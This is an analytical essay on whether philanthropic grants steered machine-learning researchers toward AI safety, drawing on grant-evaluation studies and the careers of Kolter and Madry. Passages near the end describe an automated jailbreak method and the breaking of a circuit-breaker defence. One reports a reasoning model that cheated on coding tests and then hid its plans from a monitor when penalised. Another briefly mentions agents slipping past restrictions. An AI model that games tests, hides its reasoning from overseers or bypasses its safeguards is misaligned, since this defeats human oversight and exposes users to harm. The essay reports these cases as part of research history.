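A funder could get a better estimate by comparing grant winners with rejected applicants, who also wanted the money and were willing to propose work that fitted the funder's aims. This method relies on the assumption that, among applicants who look alike in the data, the funder's choice was unrelated to what they would have studied without a grant.

*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) shows what a study can do with full access to a funder's records. The Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research gave the researchers its records for 21 funding competitions on topics it had chosen, with 1,234 applications and 152 winners. They added scientists in Sweden who published in the relevant fields but had not applied. For each scientist, they measured how closely the papers published each year resembled the text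 of the call, from five years before it to five years after. They matched scientists partly on their similarity scores in each year before the call, then compared how the groups' scores changed, using difference-in-differences. They also tested whether the groups were already diverging before the call and whether scientists had begun to shift their research in anticipation of it.

Mancuso and Broström could separate two effects because they had data on both losing applicants and non-applicants. Preparing an application can shift a researcher's topics through new ideas and contacts, which they call the application effect. The funding effect is whatever the money adds. Comparing only winners with non-applicants would combine the two effects, and in Sweden this would have been a serious mistake, since losers shifted their topics toward the call about as much as winners did. Open Philanthropy's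 discussions with Liang might likewise have influenced him even if it had not made the grant.

Public data do not allow a comparison of funded and rejected applicants for Open Philanthropy's own grants. The first four fellowship classes drew more than 1,100 applications for 30 places, but the announcements name only the winners. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round had nearly 300 applicants and 37 funded projects. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, explains in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it could not share the rejected proposals.

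Even less is public about how the robustness grantees were chosen. The published descriptions of the awards to Madry, Zico Kolter and Dimitris Tsipras mention no call for applications, other candidates or scores. If Open Philanthropy approached professors it already had in mind, there may be no rejected applicants.

Even the list of grant recipients is incomplete. According to *Our process for publishing grant pages*, Open Philanthropy publishes almost all its grants, but since 2023 it has left out most names on grants made directly to individuals. It has also removed some names from older pages. These omissions matter more for students than for professors, because professors' grants usually go to a university.

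Open Philanthropy presumably still has at least some of the fellowship applications. It could share them in confidence with independent researchers, as the Swedish foundation did. This would probably help answer the question more than any amount of further work on public records.

### Near-misses around a cut-off

If reviewers score every application and the funder funds all those above a cut-off, evaluators can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. With a cut-off of 80, an applicant who scored 81 is probably much like one who scored 79, except that only the first got the money. This design, called regression discontinuity, assumes that without the grants, applicants' later work would have shown no jump at the cut-off. It fails if reviewers raised the scores of favoured applicants to get them above the cut-off.

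No scores or cut-offs are public for the fellowship or the robustness grants. The closest thing to a cut-off is in Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 round, where it estimated that about eight of the 37 funded projects had been "below the bar" when it decided to contribute. It mostly avoided naming projects, to protect reputations. All eight received money, so a researcher would have to compare them with the best unfunded proposals, which aren't public either. Some of the eight might also have been funded without Open Philanthropy's contribution, with smaller grants for everyone else.

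Open Philanthropy traced the influence of one reviewer. Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued for 11 proposals in the first round of review. Ten advanced to the second round, probably because of his support, and four of those won grants. This is decent evidence about why four teams got money from this round, but not about what they would have studied without it.

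A lottery would isolate a grant's effect better than a cut-off would. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a review of how grants work, suggests that funders consider randomized trials of their own practices. Open Philanthropy could have picked the 20 best candidates and awarded ten fellowships among them by lottery. Winners and losers would then have been equally interested in safety on average, though with ten in each group, the two could still have differed greatly by chance.

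### Money and ideas that reach both groups

All these comparisons are harder to interpret if the comparison group also received safety funding. Kolter and five of the AI fellows had money from other safety funders, and a laboratory without an Open Philanthropy grant might have some too. Comparing such a laboratory with a grantee would measure the effect of one source of safety money relative to another, which might be close to zero even if safety money in general changes what people study.

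GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of the projects funded in 2015 would have found money elsewhere. If so, those projects would have done the same research without the grant.

An unfunded professor might also become interested in alignment through a funded colleague, a shared seminar or a shared student. Open Philanthropy wanted interest to spread, both through the fellowship's community and through the 2015 round, which it hoped would make safety research more respectable. One grantee in that round, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, later argued for similar language in a US National Science Foundation call, but Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the round had led to this.

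The more funded researchers influence colleagues in the comparison laboratories, the smaller the grants' estimated effect becomes. If 5 of the 27 points gained by those laboratories came from this influence, they would have gained 22 points without any grants. If the funded group would also have gained 22, the grants raised its share by 13 points rather than the estimated 8.

A researcher could choose comparison laboratories with no links to the grantees, but these would tend to be less similar to the grantees' own. At Berkeley alone, Open Philanthropy funded Dawn Song, David Wagner, Jacob Steinhardt and, for a time, Aditi Raghunathan, so it would be hard to find a robustness researcher there whom its grants could not have reached. Selection effects raise the estimate of a grant's effect, while ideas shared between laboratories lower it, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel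 out.

### How much can twelve laboratories show?

Suppose chance were the only source of error. Laboratories change topics for many reasons, such as a student leaving or an experiment failing. In the invented example, the change in alignment share varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. That figure is plausible, because if each laboratory publishes 20 papers before the grant and 20 after, luck in which projects work out could by itself produce a standard deviation of about 13 points.

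The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically stray from the truth by chance. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, give the formula for a difference between two group averages. With 12 laboratories in each group it comes to:

√(25²/12 + 25²/12) ≈ 10.2 points

The 95% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about −12 to 28 points. So the data would be compatible with a grant that pushed laboratories away from alignment or one that caused most of their 35-point rise.

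One can also calculate how many laboratories a study would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 8² ≈ 153 laboratories

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 12 laboratories per group, the chance of detecting an 8-point effect is only about 12%. The effect would have to be nearly 29 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A null result from a study this small would therefore be weak evidence that the grants had no effect.

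Open Philanthropy's robustness grants went to 14 researchers, too few for a funded group of 153. Adding unfunded laboratories would reduce the standard error only slightly. Even with an unlimited number, it could not fall below 25/√12, or about 7.2 points, because the uncertainty about the 12 funded laboratories would remain.

Standard formulas may understate the uncertainty. In simulations by Alvarez and colleagues with 100 untreated units and five treated ones, a common test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 15% of the time. With a single treated unit, the rate was 84%. The methods they review for such cases generally need stronger assumptions, and some have little power to detect an effect when very few units are treated. The 14 researchers are also not independent of each other. Madry, Tsipras and Ludwig Schmidt were co-authors, and three others worked in Tübingen.

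The fellowship is somewhat larger, with 41 students. If about half of them entered AI safety, the margin of error on that share would be around 15 percentage points either way, even if we knew exactly what share of similar students would enter the field without a fellowship.

### Evidence from individual cases

There are few enough grantees to study each one closely. A dated case history lists when a researcher first wrote about alignment, when the funder made contact, when the money arrived, when new students joined and when the topics changed. Sometimes one date is enough to rule out an explanation. Lauro Langosco's interest in alignment came before his fellowship, so the fellowship could not have caused it.

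Funding acknowledgements connect a grant to particular papers. If a laboratory's papers that list Open Philanthropy as a funder are about alignment and its other papers from the same years are not, the money probably contributed to the difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some laboratories thank every funder on every paper, and a professor can decide on a project first and then charge it to whichever grant fits it best.

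It also helps to ask what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | When topics change | Which papers change | After the money ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant changed the laboratory's direction | Soon after the award, whatever its year | Papers by people on the grant, then others | The new work continues |
| The grant paid for a single project | Soon after the award | Only papers by people on the grant | The laboratory returns to old topics |
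| The funder chose people who were already moving | Often before the award | Papers with and without the grant's support | The new work continues |
| Language models changed everyone's topics | After late 2022, whatever the award date | Papers in funded and unfunded laboratories | The laboratory follows the field |
| The researcher relabelled existing work | Around the application | Titles and abstracts, but not experiments | The safety language fades |

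The spread of award dates can help separate the effect of the grants from the effect of language models. Liang's grant began in 2017, Xie's first in January 2021 and Chaowei Xiao's in August 2022. If the grants changed the researchers' topics, the changes should begin at different times, but if language models changed them, the changes should cluster in 2023 whatever the award date. Timing is less helpful for telling whether a grant caused the change or the funder chose people who were already about to turn to alignment, because in both cases the change would come soon after the award.

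A few striking cases can mislead if the other funded laboratories are left out, as another invented calculation shows. Suppose a laboratory has a 40% chance of publishing its first alignment paper between a 2021 grant and the release of ChatGPT if grants change people's topics, and a 10% chance if only language models matter. One laboratory that does so favours the grant explanation by 4 to 1, and three favour it by 64 to 1 if they did not influence each other. But if the other nine of the twelve funded laboratories published no such paper, each of those nine counts against the grant explanation by 90% to 60%, or 3 to 2. All twelve together favour the grant explanation by less than 2 to 1.

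## Do research grants change what scientists work on in other fields?

Researchers have studied how grants affect what scientists work on in medicine, engineering, physics and clean energy. Most of these studies cover targeted calls, funding competitions on a topic the funder has chosen. Scientists who win them usually shift toward the funder's topic, but the shifts tend to be small, and in two of the larger studies they faded over time.

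### The price of a small change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose their own topics for most grants. It also issues targeted calls, many of which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. Scientists deciding whether to apply have to weigh the money against the trouble of working on something less familiar, so we can work out how they trade one against the other by looking at which calls they answer.

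Myers had data on 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them. PubMed, a large database of medical research, has an algorithm for suggesting related articles, and Myers used it to measure how closely each call resembled the scientist's earlier papers. The algorithm works much like cosine similarity but gives more weight to rare subjects, so two texts about the same uncommon virus count as more alike than two texts about cells.

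In simplified form, the model is:

chance of applying = a · similarity + b · money − c · expected rivals + other factors

The other factors include lasting differences between scientists, between years and between NIH institutes. Rivals matter because more funding attracts more applicants, which lowers each one's chance of winning. Myers could not observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so he predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the features of the call and the scientist's similarity to it, then added up the predictions. Leaving rivals out made scientists look less interested in money than they were.

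The ratio a/b measures how much extra money it takes to offset a topic's distance from a scientist's past work. In one version of the model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application by 17.5 in 10,000, while a pot of money one standard deviation larger raised it by only 4.1 in 10,000. It would therefore take more than four standard deviations of extra money to make up for one standard deviation of distance. Most applications come from scientists whose work is already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

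In the online appendix, Myers estimates that a one-standard-deviation change requires a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding. The published abstract doesn't include this estimate. An earlier draft gave the same figure and equated it with an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a fairly short distance. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a very similar next project. Testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), a relative of HIV, in those monkeys would be a project at the average distance. Myers estimates that the scientist would need the prospect of four times as much funding to find the SIV project as attractive as the dengue project.

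In a plain-language account of the research, Myers estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million before changing their work by 30%, much more than any common type of NIH grant pays. Yet changes of that size are common in his data. Scientists presumably make many of them for other reasons, such as a surprising result or a new method. The $4 million figure probably applies to changes that the funder wants and the scientist would not have made anyway.

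The estimate may also be a little too high as a guide to other funders. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fund areas where NIH has no active grants. Scientists may be avoiding some of those areas for reasons other than distance from their past work. On the other hand, Congress influences some of the topics, partly in response to lobbying about particular diseases, and those topics may be more attractive than average.

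Winning a targeted grant changed what scientists published. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the grant's objectives. Both differences faded after four to five years. He concluded that it may take much larger sums to change a scientist's focus permanently.

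### In Sweden, losers moved as much as winners

The Swedish study by Mancuso and Broström is less favourable to funders. It covers 21 calls from 2011 to 2018, on subjects from metal extraction to cybersecurity. They compared papers with calls using latent semantic analysis, which reduced the vocabulary of a large set of texts to 200 underlying topics. They averaged each scientist's similarity to the call over a moving three-year window to limit the influence of any one unusual paper.

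They matched scientists on past similarity to the call, seniority, gender, publication record and earlier applications. The table gives their main estimates of how much further one group moved toward the call than another, in standard deviations of the similarity score.

| Group | Compared with | Extra movement toward the call | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | Non-applicants | 0.123 | 0.02 |
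| All losing applicants | Non-applicants | 0.116 | 0.02 |
| Losers rejected before outside review | Non-applicants | 0.118 | 0.03 |
| Losers rejected after outside review | Non-applicants | 0.141 | 0.03 |
| Winners | All losing applicants | −0.016 | 0.03 |

Applicants moved toward the call's topic by about an eighth of a standard deviation more than similar scientists who had not applied, a clear but not large effect. Applicants who won grants moved no further than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for that difference is roughly −0.07 to 0.04, so even at the top of the range, the money would have added only about a third of the difference between applicants and non-applicants. With 152 winners and more than 1,000 losers, the study could rule out effects that a comparison of a dozen laboratories could not.

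Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between winners and losers in the growth of their output, though the estimate was imprecise. They checked this because winners could have used the money to hire people and publish much more on other topics, which would have lowered their average similarity to the call. They also found no sign that the winners' shift was just delayed, since applicants' movement toward the call levelled off from about the third year.

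The results for junior scientists are particularly relevant to a funder that wants to influence careers. Junior winners, especially men, showed some tendency to move away from the call's topic compared with losing applicants. The evidence is weak, but it counts against the idea that early-career grants are an easy way to steer people.

Mancuso and Broström credit the application effect for losers moving as much as winners, and think that many losers then find money elsewhere. Winners may face little pressure to stick to the topic of the call. The foundation may also have picked projects that were already well under way, so some winners would soon have been ready for something new. In their view, a targeted grant works somewhat like a prize, rewarding people who are already well placed and encouraging everyone who competes for it.

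A more sceptical explanation is that some scientists applied because they were already turning toward the topic in work they had not yet published. In that case, neither the money nor the application caused much of the shift. Mancuso and Broström (2026) report the same pattern in the journal version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, but do not claim to have fully separated the effect of funding from this selection effect.

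It isn't clear why Myers found an effect of winning and the Swedish study did not. The two studies cover different fields and measure similarity differently. Myers could also use budget limits, which made winning partly a matter of luck, while the Swedish study had to rely on matching. But even the effect Myers found was temporary.

### What happens when the money runs out

British evidence also points to a temporary effect. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. It matched recipients whose funding agency had proposed the aims of the grant with recipients who had proposed their own. The first group changed their research focus more, but both groups tended to return to their original interests when the funding expired. Everyone in the study had a grant, so it tests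 whether it matters who chooses the topic, not whether funding itself changes what people work on.

Norwegian and Swiss data give even less support to the idea that funders can steer scientists. *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, from the Research on Research Institute, compares targeted grants with ordinary ones and finds no clear evidence that targeted grants lead to larger or more abrupt changes of topic. A conference abstract from the same project, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, describes data on more than 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others, including some from a Danish foundation.

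The RoRI researchers found that papers acknowledging a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but that the same scientists' work as a whole changed much less. The scientists may have done one project for the funder and continued their other work. Someone who looks only at papers that thank Open Philanthropy could therefore conclude that a laboratory had turned to safety when most of its work had stayed the same.

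The most encouraging results for funders come from clean energy. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who had grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with matched scientists. After funding, the grant holders' papers moved closer to the grant topic than the matched scientists' papers did. The effect was largest for grants from ARPA-E, an energy research agency that explicitly tries to attract scientists new to clean energy. It was smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls for proposals.

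Some of this difference may come from applying for the grants, or from the grant holders' existing interest in energy. Still, judging by the contrast between programmes, a funder probably has a better chance of changing what people work on if it looks for newcomers and tells them it wants them to move.

### Longer and more flexible grants

Some funders take the opposite approach and let scientists choose what to work on. The best-known example is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose grants are larger, longer and less restrictive than typical NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues compared the institute's biologists with NIH grantees. According to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023), they found that the institute's biologists produced more high-impact papers but also more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. It is hard to tell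 which feature of the grants was responsible. A flexible grant could also lead scientists away from a funder's preferred topic as easily as toward it.

Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effects of a grant's size and length with a survey experiment. They asked professors at 150 large American research universities to imagine suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked, and randomly varied the amount and the number of years. The professors then chose from five strategies to show how the grant would change their work, including taking on riskier projects, expanding existing ones and pursuing projects less related to their current work.

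Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. More money did not encourage professors to change topic. Those who imagined a larger grant were more likely to say they would put it into ongoing projects than explore new work, compared with those who imagined a smaller one. All these effects were small. Changing a grant's design by a realistic amount, around 15–30%, changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1–2 percentage points.

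A second exercise measured how the professors valued money against time. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant to a researcher takes this form:

value = α · A^γ · D^(1−γ)

Here A is the amount, D is the duration in years, α is a scaling factor for each researcher, and γ measures how much money matters relative to time. The estimate of γ was about 0.8, so a 1% increase in the amount was worth about four times as much to researchers as a 1% increase in the duration. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to have a grant last a year longer.

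The researchers answered questions about imaginary grants, and they may not behave as they predicted. The experiment also compares one grant with another, so it can't show the effect of having a grant at all. But preferences differed between researchers, so a funder that changes the terms of its grants will also change who wants them. Myers and Tham concluded that grant design probably matters more for who applies than for what winners do with the money.

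Funders' choices add to this selection effect. *Research direction and science evaluation* (2025), a study of early-career scientists, finds that the direction of applicants' research helped determine who won funding in the life sciences and chemistry. In physics, measures such as publication and citation counts mattered more.

### What this predicts for the robustness grants

Taken at face value, these studies imply that Open Philanthropy's robustness grants did little to change professors' topics. The median grant was $330,000, usually over three years, or about $110,000 a year. That is close to the typical American university grant, which Myers and Tham put at $300,000 over three years. It is about a tenth of the extra $1 million a year needed for a small change in topic, according to Myers's draft. The largest grant, Aleksander Madry's, paid less than $500,000 a year.

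Changing topic probably costs less in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000, and that scientists spend years building specialized knowledge. A robustness laboratory that moves from images to language models may need more computing power, but it can keep many of its methods and can often start with a small project by one student. The dollar figures from medicine are therefore a poor guide to what a change of topic would cost Madry or Zico Kolter, but machine learning researchers very likely also prefer to stay close to what they know.

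A bigger problem with the comparison is that most robustness grants were for topics the recipients were already working on. The NIH and Swedish studies measure how far scientists moved toward the topic in the funding call, and that measure would show little change here even if the grants had fully achieved their stated aims. None of these studies tests whether scientists also adopt a funder's wider concerns and go on to work on problems that weren't named in the grant. If anything, a three-year grant for robustness research gives a professor a reason to keep working on robustness.

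The ARPA-E result also suggests that Open Philanthropy chose an unpromising group if it wanted researchers to change topics. It funded several people who were already prominent in the subfield, while ARPA-E sought newcomers. The 2025 request for proposals was much closer to the ARPA-E model because it invited people who had barely thought about its topics. If AI researchers respond as energy scientists did, it would probably move more people per dollar.

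The Swedish results raise the possibility that the AI Fellowship influenced many of the more than 1,000 people it rejected in its first four years. Applying for money may turn people toward a topic, and these applicants had to think about AI's long-term effects to write their applications. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would not reveal this influence, because both groups applied. The robustness grants are less likely to have had such an effect, since there may have been no open competition for them.

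The British and NIH results are also a reason to look at what grantees did several years after their grants ended. A three-year grant from 2021 ended around 2024, and papers written before then could easily overstate its effect. But lasting effects may be harder to recognize in machine learning than in physics or medicine. A professor who took up jailbreaks during a grant might keep working on them simply because they are now a standard subject.

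All these results apply least well to doctoral students. The studies of how topics changed mostly cover scientists who already lead their own projects, and much of what makes switching hard for them is having to give up what they have built over the years. A first-year doctoral student has little to give up and has to choose a topic anyway. A modest amount of money, or a few conversations with people who care about alignment, could therefore influence a student's choice of topic much more than a professor's.

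How a student is paid may also matter. Mancuso and Broström mention a concern that doctoral students who depend entirely on their supervisor's grants can get locked into narrowly defined projects. A student on a robustness grant might have had to work on robustness even if they had become more interested in another alignment problem. An AI fellow, with independent funding and a broad mandate, could more easily have changed topic or supervisor.

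## What did the funded professors and postdocs do next?

Aleksander Madry and Zico Kolter went from studying image classifiers to senior roles in OpenAI's safety work. Other recipients of the robustness grants took up jailbreaks, training data or the evaluation of language models, and much of that work has little to do with alignment. The careers of seven of the 14 grantees (Madry, Kolter, Ludwig Schmidt, Robin Jia, Cihang Xie, Dimitris Tsipras and Shibani Santurkar) illustrate the range. These seven are not a random sample, since they include two people known for their safety roles, and their careers can't show what anyone would have done without the money.

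Xie's first grant dates from January 2021 and Jia's from August 2021. The other five probably date from around the same time, so most of the three-year grants probably ran until about 2024. Open Philanthropy did not necessarily fund any given paper from those years, because professors usually have several funders.

### Kolter: from proofs about images to jailbreaks

Kolter's early work on robustness sought provable guarantees. Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but a defence that survives every known attack may fail against a new one. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Eric Wong and Kolter trained a classifier of handwritten digits and limited how much an attacker could change each pixel. They could not check every altered version of an image, so they calculated a larger, simpler set of outputs that was certain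 to include every output an attacker could cause. If every output in that set gave the right label, no attack within the limit could succeed. Their classifier provably got fewer than 5.8% of the test images wrong, even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to a tenth of its full range.

This method was hard to apply to large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a way around the problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They made many copies of an image, added random noise to each, had an ordinary classifier label them all and took the most common label. No change to the image smaller than R can alter that label, where

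R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common label, p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon", R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one of their classifiers provably labeled 49% of the test images correctly under any change of size less than 0.5.

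In 2023, Kolter's group turned to language models. Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues, including Kolter, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which automated the search for jailbreaks. They used a model's gradients to search for a string of text that made a compliant answer more likely when added to a harmful request.

They optimized each string to make more than one model comply with many harmful requests. To do this, they needed access to the models' inner workings, but the strings also worked on some commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not see. By trying several strings, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with most of their harmful requests, but Claude 2 complied with only about 2%.

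Kolter's subject had changed more than his method. He was a safety researcher all along under ETO's broad definition of safety, but under Silva's he became one when he switched to language models. Still, the jailbreak results showed something about alignment that the image work could not, since a string of near-gibberish could undo the chatbots' training to refuse harmful requests.

The group's later work is mostly about defences. Zou, Kolter and colleagues tried to interfere with the internal process that produces harmful answers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the representations in the original model, r, with those in a copy they were training, r′. The training minimized a combination of two quantities:

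on harmful text: max(0, cos(r, r′))

on harmless text: ‖r − r′‖

The first pushes the copy's representations of harmful text away from the original ones, so that the copy can no longer produce a coherent harmful answer. The second keeps everything else as it was. The researchers reported far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks not used in training. But Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler (2024) soon broke the defence in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* by altering the numbers that represent the input text. Their attack requires access to the model's internals, so users of an ordinary chatbot could not carry it out.

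In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues, again including Kolter, built safety into the first stage of training a language model. Developers normally train a model on web text first and teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. The researchers filtered harmful text from the start, rewrote some of it in a safer context and added examples of refusals. The share of attacks that succeeded on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This work is closer to alignment in the narrow sense than the jailbreak attacks were, because it tries to shape how a model behaves from the start.

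Kolter nevertheless describes his field largely in terms of security. The abstract of his invited talk, *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* (Kolter, 2025), is about developers enforcing their policies against people who try to get around them. It covers jailbreaks, safety pretraining and ways to stop people from copying a model by training another on its outputs. It does not mention models that pursue goals of their own, a central worry for many funders of alignment research.

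The timing does not clearly show that the grant redirected the laboratory. If it had, signs of the change would probably have appeared in 2021 or 2022. The jailbreak paper came out in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT, when robustness researchers without a grant had the same new targets to attack.

Kolter's appointments changed more abruptly than his research. In August 2024, OpenAI added him to its board, saying it wanted expertise in AI safety and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which made recommendations on the company's most important safety decisions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also a member. About five weeks later, *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee with Kolter as chair.

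The committee has real authority, at least on paper. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the committee's four members can halt the release of a system they consider unsafe. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business in 2025. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit that formally controls the company, and can attend all meetings of the company's board as a non-member.

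It's unclear how much he has used these powers. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until certain protections were in place, but would not say whether it had ever made such a request. In September 2026, Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* described him as still leading the committee. He had not commented publicly on incidents in which OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and into outside computer systems. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, was about to join the committee.

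The job covers far more than alignment. Kolter's concerns in the 2025 interview included agents that leak data, theft of a model's parameters, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the effects of chatbots on mental health. There is also little reason to think that the grant brought him to OpenAI, since he was close enough to its founders to attend its launch party in 2015, years before the robustness grants. Kolter also lists posts at Bosch and at Gray Swan AI, an AI security company he co-founded, so his work on attacks and defences could also have had support from outside philanthropy.

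### Madry: in and out of safety roles

Madry was already one of the best-known researchers in the subfield before his grant, largely because of his work on adversarial training. His group had also proposed an explanation for why adversarial examples exist. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Tsipras, Madry and others tested it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019).

They took a picture of, say, a dog and altered it slightly until a classifier labelled it "cat". They put the altered picture in a new training set with the label "cat", and did the same for the rest of their pictures. To a person, almost every label in the new set looked wrong. But a classifier trained only on this set did surprisingly well at recognizing unaltered pictures. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, although people can't see them. So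 an adversarial example may exploit something useful that the model has learned, rather than a random fault.

Around the time of the grant, the group did a good deal of work on how training data shape a model. Ilyas, Sung Min Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on different random subsets of the same data. For any given test image, they could then fit a simple formula:

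predicted output = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if a particular training image was in the subset and 0 if not, and each w measures how much including that image changes the output. This simple sum predicted the outputs well even though the classifiers are complex. Researchers can use it to trace a mistake back to the images that caused it, which fits Open Philanthropy's interest in interpretability. It is equally useful to someone who only wants a more accurate classifier.

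*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), by Hadi Salman, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues, including Madry, uses adversarial examples to protect people against fake pictures of themselves. It describes tiny changes to a photograph that make it hard for an image-generating model to produce realistic edits. This is a safety application in the everyday sense, but it has no obvious connection to controlling much more capable systems.

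Madry then moved to a job much closer to the funder's concerns. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and led its new Preparedness team, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). The team assessed whether the company's most advanced models could contribute to catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or actions the models take on their own.

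Madry held that post for about a year. In July 2024, OpenAI moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning, sources told CNBC (*OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, NBC Connecticut). OpenAI said that he would still work on core AI safety. The company had an interest in saying so, but two publications from the following months give the claim some support.

The first is *MLE-bench* (2024), in which Jun Shern Chan, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues, including Madry, measured how well AI agents do machine learning engineering. They tested the agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a task. The best combination of model and supporting software did well enough to earn at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. The test is relevant to preparedness because agents that are good at this work could speed up AI development.

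The second is an alignment paper by almost any definition. Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, including Madry and the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While training a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, they found that it sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They had a second model read the reasoning and flag any cheating. This worked much better than checking only the first model's actions, because the reasoning often contained an explicit plan to cheat.

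The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. A developer who trains a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning may lose one of the best ways to catch it misbehaving. Madry's share of the work is unclear because the study has many authors. But it appeared eight months after he left the Preparedness team, so someone who classified him by job title would have missed his clearest published contribution to alignment.

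Madry left OpenAI in May 2026. According to La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he said when he left that he wanted to work on how AI would transform the economy. He came back five months later. In a post on 19 October, he wrote that what he had thought was a departure "became more of a sabbatical", and that the safety challenges of increasingly capable AI now had to be a central priority. Pachocki said he had asked Madry to return and work with him on the pace of AI progress and its implications. A month before Madry's return, OpenAI had for the first time given a model its highest rating for dangerous cyber capabilities. Infobae reported that Madry remained on leave from his MIT professorship.

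A study that used careers to measure a shift, with a single follow-up date, could have counted Madry as either a success or a failure for the grant, depending on the date. In June 2024, he was running a team that assessed catastrophic risks. By June 2026, he had left to work on the economic uses of AI, and by the end of October he was working on safety again.

He also returned more than two years after a three-year grant from around 2021 would have ended, and he did so following a direct request from OpenAI. The grant may have contributed to his earlier turn toward safety, but there is evidence of much more direct reasons for his return.

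### Xie: safety work alongside ordinary vision research

Xie began with defences for image models. He, Yuxin Wu, Laurens van der Maaten and others noticed that small changes to an image cause a lot of noise in a network's intermediate calculations. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), they added components that filter out this noise and combined them with adversarial training. Their system won a competition that year by labelling 50.6% of images correctly against 48 attackers it had not faced before.

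He also used adversarial examples to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary pictures, a goal unrelated to attackers. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), Xie, Mingxing Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary and altered pictures together, but kept separate statistics for the two kinds within the network. So even before the grant, a robustness researcher could use much the same techniques to advance machine learning in general.

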